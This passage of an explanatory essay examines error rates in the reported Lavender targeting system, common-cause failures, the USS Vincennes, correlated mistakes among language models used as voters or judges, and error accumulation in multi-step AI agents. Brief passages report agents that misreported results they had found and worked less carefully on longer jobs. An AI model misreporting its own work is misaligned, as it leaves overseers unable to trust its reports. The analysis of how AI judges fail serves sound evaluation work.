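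Human Rights Watch (2024) found support for this description in a February 2023 presentation by an Israeli intelligence officer about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The organization believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The evidence that a scoring system existed therefore doesn't come only from anonymous officers, although Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used the system.

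The 90% figure came from a check about two weeks into the war. Abraham reports that intelligence staff manually reviewed a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and found that it had been right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The figure is therefore the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that were right, which already takes the base rate into account.

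Someone who took it to mean that the system classifies 90% of all people correctly would reach a very different conclusion. Suppose that Gaza had two million residents and 40,000 were militants. A system that classified 90% of each group correctly would mark 36,000 militants and 196,000 other people, so about 84% of those it marked would be wrong. It would also mark more than six times as many people as the officers reported.

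On the correct reading, the system would have wrongly marked 10% of 37,000 people, or 3,700. In a population of two million, that is only about one non-militant in 530, a much lower error rate than that of the detector at the start of this section, but it still amounts to thousands of people. If the sample had 300 names, sampling error would mean the true accuracy could be from about 87% to 93%, and the number of people wrongly marked from about 2,500 to 5,000.

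Even that range assumes that the sample was typical of all 37,000. The threshold could also change, and lowering it adds people with weaker scores. If officers lowered it to add 10,000 names, of whom 60% (an invented figure) were militants, the 90% figure would no longer apply to the whole list. The list would grow by about a quarter, and the number of wrong names would more than double, from 3,700 to 7,700.

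People's behaviour also changed after the test. A book by the head of the intelligence unit behind the presentation describes a similar "target machine", and Human Rights Watch notes that its signs of suspicion include repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Six days into the war, Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza. Many must have changed address several times over the following months, and a system trained on data from quieter times can flag people as suspicious when they lose or share phones in an emergency. Outsiders don't know whether Lavender used these signs, but Common Dreams reports that one officer said most of its mistakes came from phones that had passed to someone else.

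The staff checked whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. Israel's own rules define a lawful target much more narrowly, as a member of an armed group or someone taking a direct part in the fighting. If the checkers counted looser ties as correct, fewer than 90% of the people marked were lawful targets. The checkers presumably worked from intelligence files. If so, the 90% figure measures how often the software agreed with analysts who could be mistaken.

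The 90% figure also covers only the classification of individuals, not the rest of the targeting chain. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, separates deciding who may lawfully be attacked, classifying individuals, and then identifying and locating them, and points out that each stage can put civilians at risk. According to Abraham, software also miscounted the civilians in a household, and bombs sometimes hit a home when the intended target was not there.

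### What the Israeli military denies

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. The IDF (2024, updated October 2026) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database for cross-referencing intelligence and denies that it is a list of people eligible for attack. It says that an analyst must identify each target, an authorised officer must approve it, and neither may rely on the database alone. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, quotes the military's response to a documentary co-directed by Abraham: "Artificial intelligence has never independently selected targets to strike in the IDF." The military added that the film's interviewees had usually seen only the early, intelligence stages of the process.

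Much of the IDF's statement describes what its rules allow, while the officers describe what they say happened, including human approval that took about 20 seconds per target. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' accounts, and Wolf treats the system as an illustration because its factual basis is in dispute. The IDF gives no accuracy figure, so the 90% is the only public one.

The dispute changes what the 3,700 would mean. If analysts investigated every name as the rules require, it is the number of wrong leads in a database, and far fewer people may have been attacked by mistake. If the officers are right, there was little checking to prevent a wrongly marked person from being bombed. The 3,700 is not a count of deaths in either case, since not everyone on the list was attacked and many strikes killed people who had never been on it.

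Whether such an error rate is tolerable is a separate question from how accurate the system is. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence research institute RUSI, criticises the reported acceptance of a 10% misidentification rate and finds no sign that the military corrected the system as it went along. It concludes that the military used its AI tools more for speed than for accuracy.

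At the same error rate, a system that produces targets faster makes more errors in the same time. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) reports that the Israeli army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day. This was more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel argues that AI made this scale possible, and that more accurate bombs had earlier led Israel to bomb more. The article is an outspoken opinion piece, and it can't show how many of the 15,000 targets came from AI.

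### What to report with a rate

An error rate should come with the number of cases it will apply to and a description of the population it was measured on, including the quality of the inputs and how common true cases are. Its denominator should also be clear, because "wrong about 1% of harmless cases" is easy to confuse with "1% of alarms are wrong." If only one case in 1,000 is a true case, a system that is wrong about 1% of harmless cases can have 91% of its alarms be false.

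Makers usually know only the error rate of their product, while the buyer knows how many cases it will handle. A buyer can therefore start from the number of errors it can accept and work backwards to the error rate it needs. Suppose an airport screens 100,000 passengers a day and has enough staff to deal with ten false alarms. It needs a scanner that wrongly flags no more than one harmless passenger in 10,000. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester would have to screen about 30,000 harmless passengers, carrying the sorts of bags that people bring to that airport, and get no false alarms.

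## When checks and human review catch errors, and when they do not

People often accept a tool's error rate because someone will check its output. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors, together they should miss only 1%, provided that the errors the first missed are no harder for the second to catch than any others. Often they are harder, because a smudged form is difficult for everyone, and two people who trained at the same firm may have learned the same wrong rule.

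In a common-cause failure, several components fail at once because of what the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, calls "shared root causes". ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* lists vibration, heat, contamination and bad maintenance as typical causes. Nuclear engineers worry about these failures because reactors depend on backup equipment, and a shared cause can disable the backup along with the original. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on calculating such failures to an American reactor study of 1975.

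The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. Suppose a fifth of each reviewer's misses do, so β is 0.2. Of 1,000 errors, both reviewers miss the same 20. Each also misses 80 for reasons of their own, and about 8% of the first reviewer's 80, or six, get past the second by chance. Together they miss about 26, or 2.6%. If each reviewer misses a share *q* of the errors, the share that both miss is roughly

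β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²,

which here is 0.02 + 0.0064, or 2.64%.

With independent misses, a third reviewer would reduce 1% to 0.1%. With β at 0.2, a third reviewer reduces 2.64% only to about 2.05%, and no number of extra reviewers gets it below 2%. Finding two reviewers with less in common would help more. If β were 0.1, two of them would miss only 1.8%. (The method is an approximation, since a real shared cause might affect two reviewers out of three.)

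### Checking a record against itself

Suppose a warehouse clerk types 1,000 address labels from a customer database. In the database, 30 of the addresses are out of date, and the clerk mistypes ten others. A second clerk compares every label with the database and catches nine of the ten typing errors. The 30 outdated addresses match the database, so they all pass. The warehouse can truthfully report that its check catches 90% of typing errors, but the check only reduces the number of wrong labels from 40 to 31.

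For errors in the database itself, β is 1, and ten more clerks making the same comparison would find none of them. A clerk might notice a postcode that doesn't exist, but to learn that a customer has moved, the clerk needs information from outside the database, such as a phone call or a returned parcel. The officials who approved the targets in Belgrade and Minab were in much the same position as the second clerk.

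### Programs written separately

In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming as a way to make software more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority's answer. They hoped that teams working separately would make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

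Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

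Individually, six of the versions never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if their failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 of the million cases. They actually did so on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight versions failed at once.

The students made some of the same mistakes. For example, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one checked for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all occurred at both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. They suggest, among other explanations, that some parts of a problem are harder than others, whoever works on them.

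Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the Knight and Leveson experiment was a casual classroom exercise, and that their own more disciplined experiments had found few shared faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had counted faults in the code without testing whether the programs failed together. They added that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had since run that test on 20 other programs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. This is Knight and Leveson's side of the dispute, but the NASA result counts against the critics' objection because the programmers in that study had worked in much the way the critics recommended.

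Voting reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and they never concluded that it was useless. Their reply gives an average of about 700 failures per million cases for a single version and 40 for three versions that vote. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure counts imply that the figure for three would have been about one. An engineer who had assumed independence would therefore have expected about a fortieth of the failures that occurred.

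### People checking machines

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. Both weaken human review because a reviewer who has already seen the machine's answer is no longer independent of it, since a wrong answer can cause the reviewer's mistake.

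*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings they saw came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two, assuming that their rates applied to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions.

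| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct over the 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | About 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | About 64% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | About 71% |

Copying every suggestion would have given the right answer for 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. The most experienced radiologists barely improved on the supposed AI, and the others did worse than it. On average, the most experienced correctly read between five and six of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, but misread about five of the 28 with right ones. A person and a machine together can do better than the machine alone only if the person knows when to overrule it.

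The figures don't include the radiologists' accuracy without suggestions, so we can't tell whether the radiologists did better with the AI than alone. It is also unusual for an AI product on sale to be wrong 30% of the time. Radiologists would have more reason to trust a more accurate AI, but they might also be less alert to its rare mistakes.

Other doctors have resisted bad advice more often. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians rejected a machine's false diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in three quarters of cases. Across these two experiments, human review caught between a fifth and three quarters of the machine's errors, so a reader who knows only that a doctor checks every result can infer little about how many errors remain.

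A hospital could ask doctors to write down their own judgement before they see the machine's. This would keep their first opinion independent, but the machine's answer could still influence their final decision. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a diagnostic system in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for the computer's wrong one in 6% of cases.

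### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar, displayed them to the crew and recorded the data on tape. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the tapes with what the crew had reported.

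| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, about 13,000 feet at launch | Descending, 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder signal | Only the type of code the airport had assigned to the airliner | Also a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

The airliner had taken off from an airport that fighters also used. An operator picked up the F-14 code once, possibly from another aircraft on the ground, and reported a fighter. Another crew member then labeled the aircraft an F-14 on the large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers had less than four minutes to decide after first hearing of the aircraft.

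As the aircraft came closer, one crew member repeatedly reported that it was descending towards the ship. The large screens could not show altitude, which appeared only as a number on smaller displays at the crew's consoles. Rogers's adviser on air threats passed on the report without looking at the display directly in front of him. He later told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Three others on duty supported the report, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed the inquiry, noted that they might not have reached that conclusion independently.

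The nearby frigate Sides could have provided a better check. It had also tracked the aircraft, and its captain had decided that the aircraft was no threat. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, he took it for an airliner but did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that Vincennes had better information.

The inquiry concluded that Aegis had "functioned as designed" and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. Crootof, by contrast, calls automation bias a primary cause and writes that Aegis mislabelled the airliner as a fighter. The inquiry's evidence fits this account poorly, because people supplied the label and the crew disregarded correct data from Aegis. But anyone who saw "F-14" on a large screen could easily have thought the computer had identified the plane.

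Another explanation gives the machine a larger role. Aegis first numbered the flight 4474, then switched to 4131, the number that Sides was using. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the computer reassigned 4474 to an American jet, so when Rogers asked about 4474 and was told that it was descending, the answer was true of the jet. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, examines the same mix-up as a possible cause.

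The tapes give this some support. About two minutes before the launch, someone on Vincennes briefly selected track 4474, which was flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew reported for the airliner. The general who endorsed the inquiry preferred the explanation that a crew member under stress had seen what he expected to see. The inquiry did not resolve the matter. The American military was also investigating itself, and it found no negligence by any of its personnel.

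### AI models checking each other

A company can now get second opinions cheaply by having several language models answer the same question and taking a vote, or by having one model judge another's work. Both methods depend on the models making different mistakes.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the interceptor program, using AI agents in place of students. Of 69 versions, 48 passed the screening. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was drawing a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and it occurred in all three programming languages.

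Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for one version to 131 for a group of three. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad version accounted for more than half of all the failures, and any two good versions could outvote it. Voting could not remove mistakes that most of a group shared, and the worst groups of three failed 419 times.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) studied code from 12 models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability by three percentage points, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the gain possible with independent failures. Even the most reliable pairing of models, at 97%,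 did slightly worse than the better of the two alone, at 98%.

Models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. If they had guessed at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of them, but a majority vote can't pick out the one that is right. (Nor does a user always know in advance which model is best.)

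*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together. For human forecasters, the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging the forecasts of three equally good forecasters reduces the typical error by about 42% when their errors are unrelated, 32% at a correlation of 0.2, and only 8% at 0.77. Some of the correlation may come from events that nobody could have predicted. The human range comes from earlier research, so the gap between people and models is less certain than the correlation among the models.

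Shared errors can greatly weaken an AI judge. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, and a judge answers each question itself and approves the model's answer if the two match. If the judge is wrong on 10% of those questions, and its wrong answers match the model's a third of the time, it approves about three of the 100. If it is wrong on 60% of them, because they are hard for both models, and its wrong answers match 87% of the time, it approves about 52. (The 10% and 60% are invented.) The judge's accuracy over all questions could be the same in both cases.

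The evidence is mixed on whether better models will solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, as did models from the same developer. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' programs failed in more distinctive ways than weaker models' programs did. The two studies measured different things, since two programs can fail the same test with different outputs. Good models may also choose some wrong answers on a multiple-choice test because those answers are nearly right. Both studies support using models from different developers, though even those often fail together.

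### Running the code and checking the proof

A person who runs a program doesn't need another opinion on whether it crashes. Nogueira and colleagues ran three simple tests on each program before any voting, and discarded the 40.8% that failed at least one. This raised the share of programs that were right on every test in the study from 40% to 68%. The screening by Ron and colleagues excluded 21 versions, including five that crashed immediately and four that gave wrong results. (The other 12 had never produced the required program.)

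Testing catches a fault only if it includes an input that the fault affects. If a fault affects 419 inputs in a million, 200 random tests have about an 8% chance of revealing it, and 10,000 have a 98% chance. Someone also has to know the correct results. The researchers had reference solutions to compare with, which a company commissioning a new program usually lacks.

Tests can also omit the cases that the program mishandles. In their reply to critics, Knight and Leveson cite a study in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. A programmer who forgets that 180 degrees makes a straight line will probably forget to test for it. A company that has one AI model write both the program and its tests runs the same risk.

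A mathematical proof can cover every possible input. A proof checker is a program that tests each step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic, so it rejects an invalid step even if a dozen models have accepted it. People still have to check that the proven statement is the one they need. For example, a programmer might ask for a proof that a program always returns a list of names in alphabetical order, but forget to require that the list contain all the original names. A program that always returns an empty list would then pass.

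## What happens to accuracy when AI agents work in many steps

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to complete a request, and errors can build up over those steps. One way to measure the effect is to give an agent each part of a job separately, then the whole job, and compare the results.

### One analysis, in parts and as a whole

Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, ran this comparison on an analysis of fruit fly experiments. In these experiments, scientists use light to alter the activity of particular nerve cells, film the flies, and test whether they walk differently. The analysis has seven stages. The software's tasks include tracking every fly through the video, locating 21 points on its body, detecting when it is walking, and dividing each leg's motion into phases on and off the ground. The last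 stage compares ten genetic lines of flies with a control group.

Writing the software for one stage can take a scientist hours to months. An agent passed a stage if its software did about as well as the scientists' own, within a margin chosen with the help of experts. Horstmann and colleagues tested four agents, which paired two models from early 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) with different agent software. Each agent had three trials at each stage.

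The agents did well on several stages when each was tested alone. Nearly all trials at detecting walking passed, for example, and three of the four agents usually passed at locating the body points. But none of the 12 trials at tracking the flies passed, and only one agent ever divided the leg motion correctly.

Two of the agents, Claude Code and Codex, then received the raw video and had to carry out the whole analysis. The table gives the number of passes at the last stage, with the average score in brackets (1 is a pass).

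| What the agent had to do | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The last stage alone | 3 of 3 (1.00) | 1 of 3 (0.73) |
| The whole analysis, with instructions for every stage | 0 of 3 (0.47) | 0 of 3 (0.30) |
| The same, with correct fly tracks supplied | 0 of 3 (0.53) | 0 of 3 (0.33) |
| The same, with correct results supplied for every earlier stage | 2 of 3 (0.93) | 1 of 3 (0.83) |
| The whole analysis, with only the goal described | 0 of 3 (0.47) | 0 of 3 (0.23) |

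Given correct inputs, the last stage regained most of the accuracy it had lost, so most of the loss arose earlier in the chain. Correcting only the fly tracks made little difference because other early stages were also failing. These results are expected because neither agent had ever passed at tracking flies or dividing leg motion, and a chain that needs both should fail every time.

The results for three of the middle stages are more informative because Horstmann and colleagues graded these stages separately, for instance on held-out test data, so earlier mistakes could not affect the grade. The agents still did worse than when they were given each stage alone. Both agents had usually passed the stage of locating the body points when given it alone, but in the full chain they passed it in only one of six trials. They passed the stage of detecting walking in three of six.

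The agents had the same instructions in both settings but worked less carefully on the larger job. This is a different problem from an early error carrying through to later steps. Nearly half of the files they submitted for these two stages broke the required format, so nobody could evaluate them. Claude Code trained its networks for fewer rounds, and Codex left out a training technique that it had used every time it did the stage alone.

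With only three trials, an agent that passes all of them could still have a true pass rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. The study also covers only one analysis, and newer models may do better. But the drop appears for both agents and in several stages, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

### The same steps in a longer task

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) found a similar effect with many more trials and a much simpler task. A language model gets a starting number and two lists. At each step, it multiplies its current number by the next entry in one list and adds the next entry in the other. The 24-step version of each problem is identical to the first half of the 48-step version, so any difference in accuracy on those 24 steps must come from what surrounds them.

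Zhao ran 100 problems eight times each as a 24-step task and eight times each as a 48-step task. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 (72%) when it continued to step 48. Accuracy was also lower in the longer task in three further experiments with new problems. One of these used a second model, whose accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps.

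Zhao's figures imply that the model completed 48 steps in at most 22% of runs. Squaring its result on the short task would have predicted about 76%. That estimate was too high because the product rule requires accuracies measured inside the chain, and the short-task result was measured outside it.

Longer lists in the prompt caused most of the drop in accuracy on the first model and about half on the second. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct 24th number, its error rate returned to the short-task level. Splitting a long job may help, but someone has to check that each piece starts from a correct value. Both models were fairly small and used no tools, so the effect could be much weaker in the best agents.

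### When compounding is only one explanation

When an agent does worse than a simpler method, accumulated errors are not necessarily the cause. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) compared three ways of using a language model to answer questions about a program's code, such as how a user's input reaches a database. The model could directly write a query for an analysis tool, fill in a fixed form that ordinary software turned into a query, or act as an agent that called tools in up to ten steps. The model tried 20 tasks three times with each method, for 60 trials per method.

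On Qwen 2.5 72B, the form gave the right result in 58.3% of trials, direct queries in 43.3%, and the agent in 25.0%. The agent used about eight times as much text as the form and never solved a task the form could not. It also came last on the two smaller models for which Narasimhan had usable results.

The agent took 4.8 steps on average. Narasimhan calculates that a task of this length would succeed about 59% of the time if each step were 90% accurate, and calls this consistent with the gap. But 59% is far above the agent's actual success rate of 25%. Compounding alone would explain that result only if each step were about 75% accurate, and the experiment did not measure per-step accuracy. Narasimhan acknowledges that the experiment did not isolate compounding as the cause.

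Several other things could have lowered the agent's score. In eight of the 60 trials it reached the ten-step limit without giving an answer, and sometimes it found the right result but misreported it. Grading was less exact for the agent because it compared a written answer with the tool's raw output. A looser standard raised the agent's score from 25% to 35%. The form had an advantage because Narasimhan had built its software to cover all 20 tasks. The comparison is a good reason to use the form for this kind of work, but it can't measure how fast an agent's errors build up.

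Even a large real-world sample can leave the accuracy of the whole system unknown. Morris and colleagues tested their workflow software at three clinics in 2025, and it completed 97.08% of 8,728 runs. A run counted as completed if the software created an order in the clinic's health records. The figure therefore covers only the transfer between two systems, not the correctness of the order or the later steps in the patient's care.

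Morris and colleagues calculate that a workflow with ten such boundaries would succeed about 74% of the time if every boundary were equally reliable and failures were independent. This is probably too low, because the success rate varied by clinic. It was 98.96% at one clinic, 100% at another with only 102 runs, and 88.90% at the third. Applying each clinic's rate to its own runs gives about 79% for ten boundaries. Many failures happened when staff lacked permission to place an order, and a better AI model would not have prevented them. A doctor without permission will fail at the first order and at the tenth, so a workflow with ten orders would fail for this reason only slightly more often than a workflow with one. The true success rate could therefore be higher than 79%.

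### Success on every attempt

Two agents with the same average success rate can also differ in consistency, like the two couriers in the first section. Researchers often describe the difference with pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, and pass@*k*, the chance that at least one does.

Suppose two agents each succeed in 70% of runs. The first always solves the same seven tasks in ten and never solves the other three, so however many attempts it gets, it solves 70% of tasks at least once and the same 70% every time. The second has a 70% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Over eight attempts, it solves nearly every task at least once but only 5.8% of tasks all eight times. A programmer who can test eight versions and keep one that works might prefer the second agent.

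Zhang (2026) notes in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* that early agents in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, succeeded on all eight attempts at a task less than 25% of the time in one domain. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. They found that agents that can solve a task still often fail to do so consistently, even with the models' adjustable randomness set to zero where possible. Accuracy improved much faster than reliability over that period. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

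Errors in a test can make agents look worse than they are. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, because other researchers had found mistakes in the remaining 24, such as wrong answer keys. Accuracy was significantly higher on the corrected set.

Agents look more consistent in some other tests. In the fruit fly study, all three trials had the same outcome for 73% of agent-task pairs. Zhao cites an analysis of software tasks in which all the runs had the same outcome in 83% of sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Part of the difference may come from the choice of tasks, since nearly every agent will be consistent on tasks that are very easy or far too hard for it.

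### Time horizons

The best-known measure of how agents cope with longer tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs an agent on them and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

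An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours fails about half of the tasks that would take a person that long, so the figure doesn't mean that the agent can be left to work for two hours. The horizon can be much shorter when the required success rate is 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, relays METR's figures for GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes.

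Those values are already out of date. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's tasks had become too easy to measure it well, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds much longer tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on work that calls for judgement. For instance, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

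The trend is better established than any single time horizon. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more. In a note from March, METR (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in the human completion times could also move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

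The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared human times with how hard the tasks were for 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rose as human time increased from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

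### Whether the risk of failure falls during a task

If an agent had the same small chance of failing in every minute of human work, its success rate would fall like the radioactivity of a decaying element. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that this simple model fitted METR's early data well. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

2^(−*t*/*h*),

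where *h* is the 50% horizon, or half-life. This is the product rule with minutes in place of links. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

The model does less well away from the 50% mark. For GPT-5 it predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, and METR's figure was 25. In February 2026 Ord gave the model up, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to the data:

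2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*).

This is the old model when *k* is 1, but when *k* is below 1, the risk per minute appears to fall as a task goes on. Hamilton found values of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. If people and agents had the same 50% horizon, people would therefore do better than agents on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

The choice of curve matters most to people who need high reliability. The table applies three curves to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's type of curve is drawn to pass through both values METR published, so it matches the 80% horizon by design.

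| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a task four times as long as the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 44 minutes | 2 minutes | 6% |
| Falling risk (*k* = 0.6) | 21 minutes | 7 seconds | 20% |
| METR's type of curve | 25 minutes | 29 seconds | 24% |

METR's data can't show which curve is right at a 99% success rate. In Hamilton's fits, the 99% horizons from the last two kinds of curve differed by a factor of 20. Ord concludes that horizons at this success rate, which much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain".

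Zhao raises the more basic problem that these curves can't show how risk changes within a task. Suppose an agent never fails on half of all tasks and has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of the other half. It would complete 75% of one-hour tasks, 62.5% of two-hour tasks and 56.25% of three-hour tasks. Taken as a single curve, these rates suggest that the risk of failure falls from 25% in the first hour to 17% in the second and 10% in the third, even though the risk within each task is constant. The apparent risk falls because, as tasks get longer, more of the ones the agent completes come from the half it never fails.

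Repeated runs can help distinguish these explanations. The imaginary agent succeeds twice in a row on 62.5% of one-hour tasks, the same as its success rate for single runs on two-hour tasks. If the risk of failure stays constant within each task, the success rate for two runs in a row equals the rate for a single run on tasks twice as long. If the risk rises during a task, the two-run rate equals the rate for a single run on tasks less than twice as long.

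When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, none of the main analyses showed a falling risk. The basic version suggested a rising risk for all five leading models in METR's older data and for nine of ten in the newer data. But it didn't suggest a rising risk for any of the ten when Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people rather than estimated how long they would take.

The test also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, apart from random variation. This can be false. In Zhao's arithmetic experiment, the same steps were harder in a longer task. METR's results can therefore help a buyer guess how often an agent will complete similar tasks of a given length, but they don't show whether an agent that has worked well for an hour has become safer to leave alone.

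### Whether long tasks must fail

Many discussions of agents use the product rule to argue that agents can't be trusted with long tasks. No agent is right every time, so if each step can ruin the result, a long enough task will almost certainly fail. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, calls this failure "a mathematical certainty".

Mittal tested nine mostly older models on tasks of different lengths. In one, an agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, and could see where each link led only by inspecting it. Qwen 2.5 72B always succeeded with chains of two or four links, but its success rate fell to 87% with eight links and 13% with 16. With a constant error rate, 87% at eight links would mean about 76% at 16. The agent therefore did much worse than the product rule predicts, which fits Zhao's finding that steps become harder in longer tasks. (Mittal's projections for other benchmarks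 are best ignored. They give a 42% success rate for eight steps at an average reliability of 0.61, but 0.61^8 is only about 2%.)

Mittal attributes the drop in accuracy to the number of steps rather than the amount of text, because models did worse when given a shortened history. Zhao found that longer input caused much of the drop. These results can both be true if models do worse when they lose useful notes and also when they have to search through more material.

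The argument that long tasks must fail also depends on errors being permanent. If later steps repair them often enough, task length hardly matters, as in the recovery model described earlier. The evidence on whether agents do this is mixed. Mittal's agents rarely recovered after a first mistake. Zhang cites a study in which performance dropped by an average of 39% when instructions arrived over several messages, because models committed to an answer too early and did not recover.

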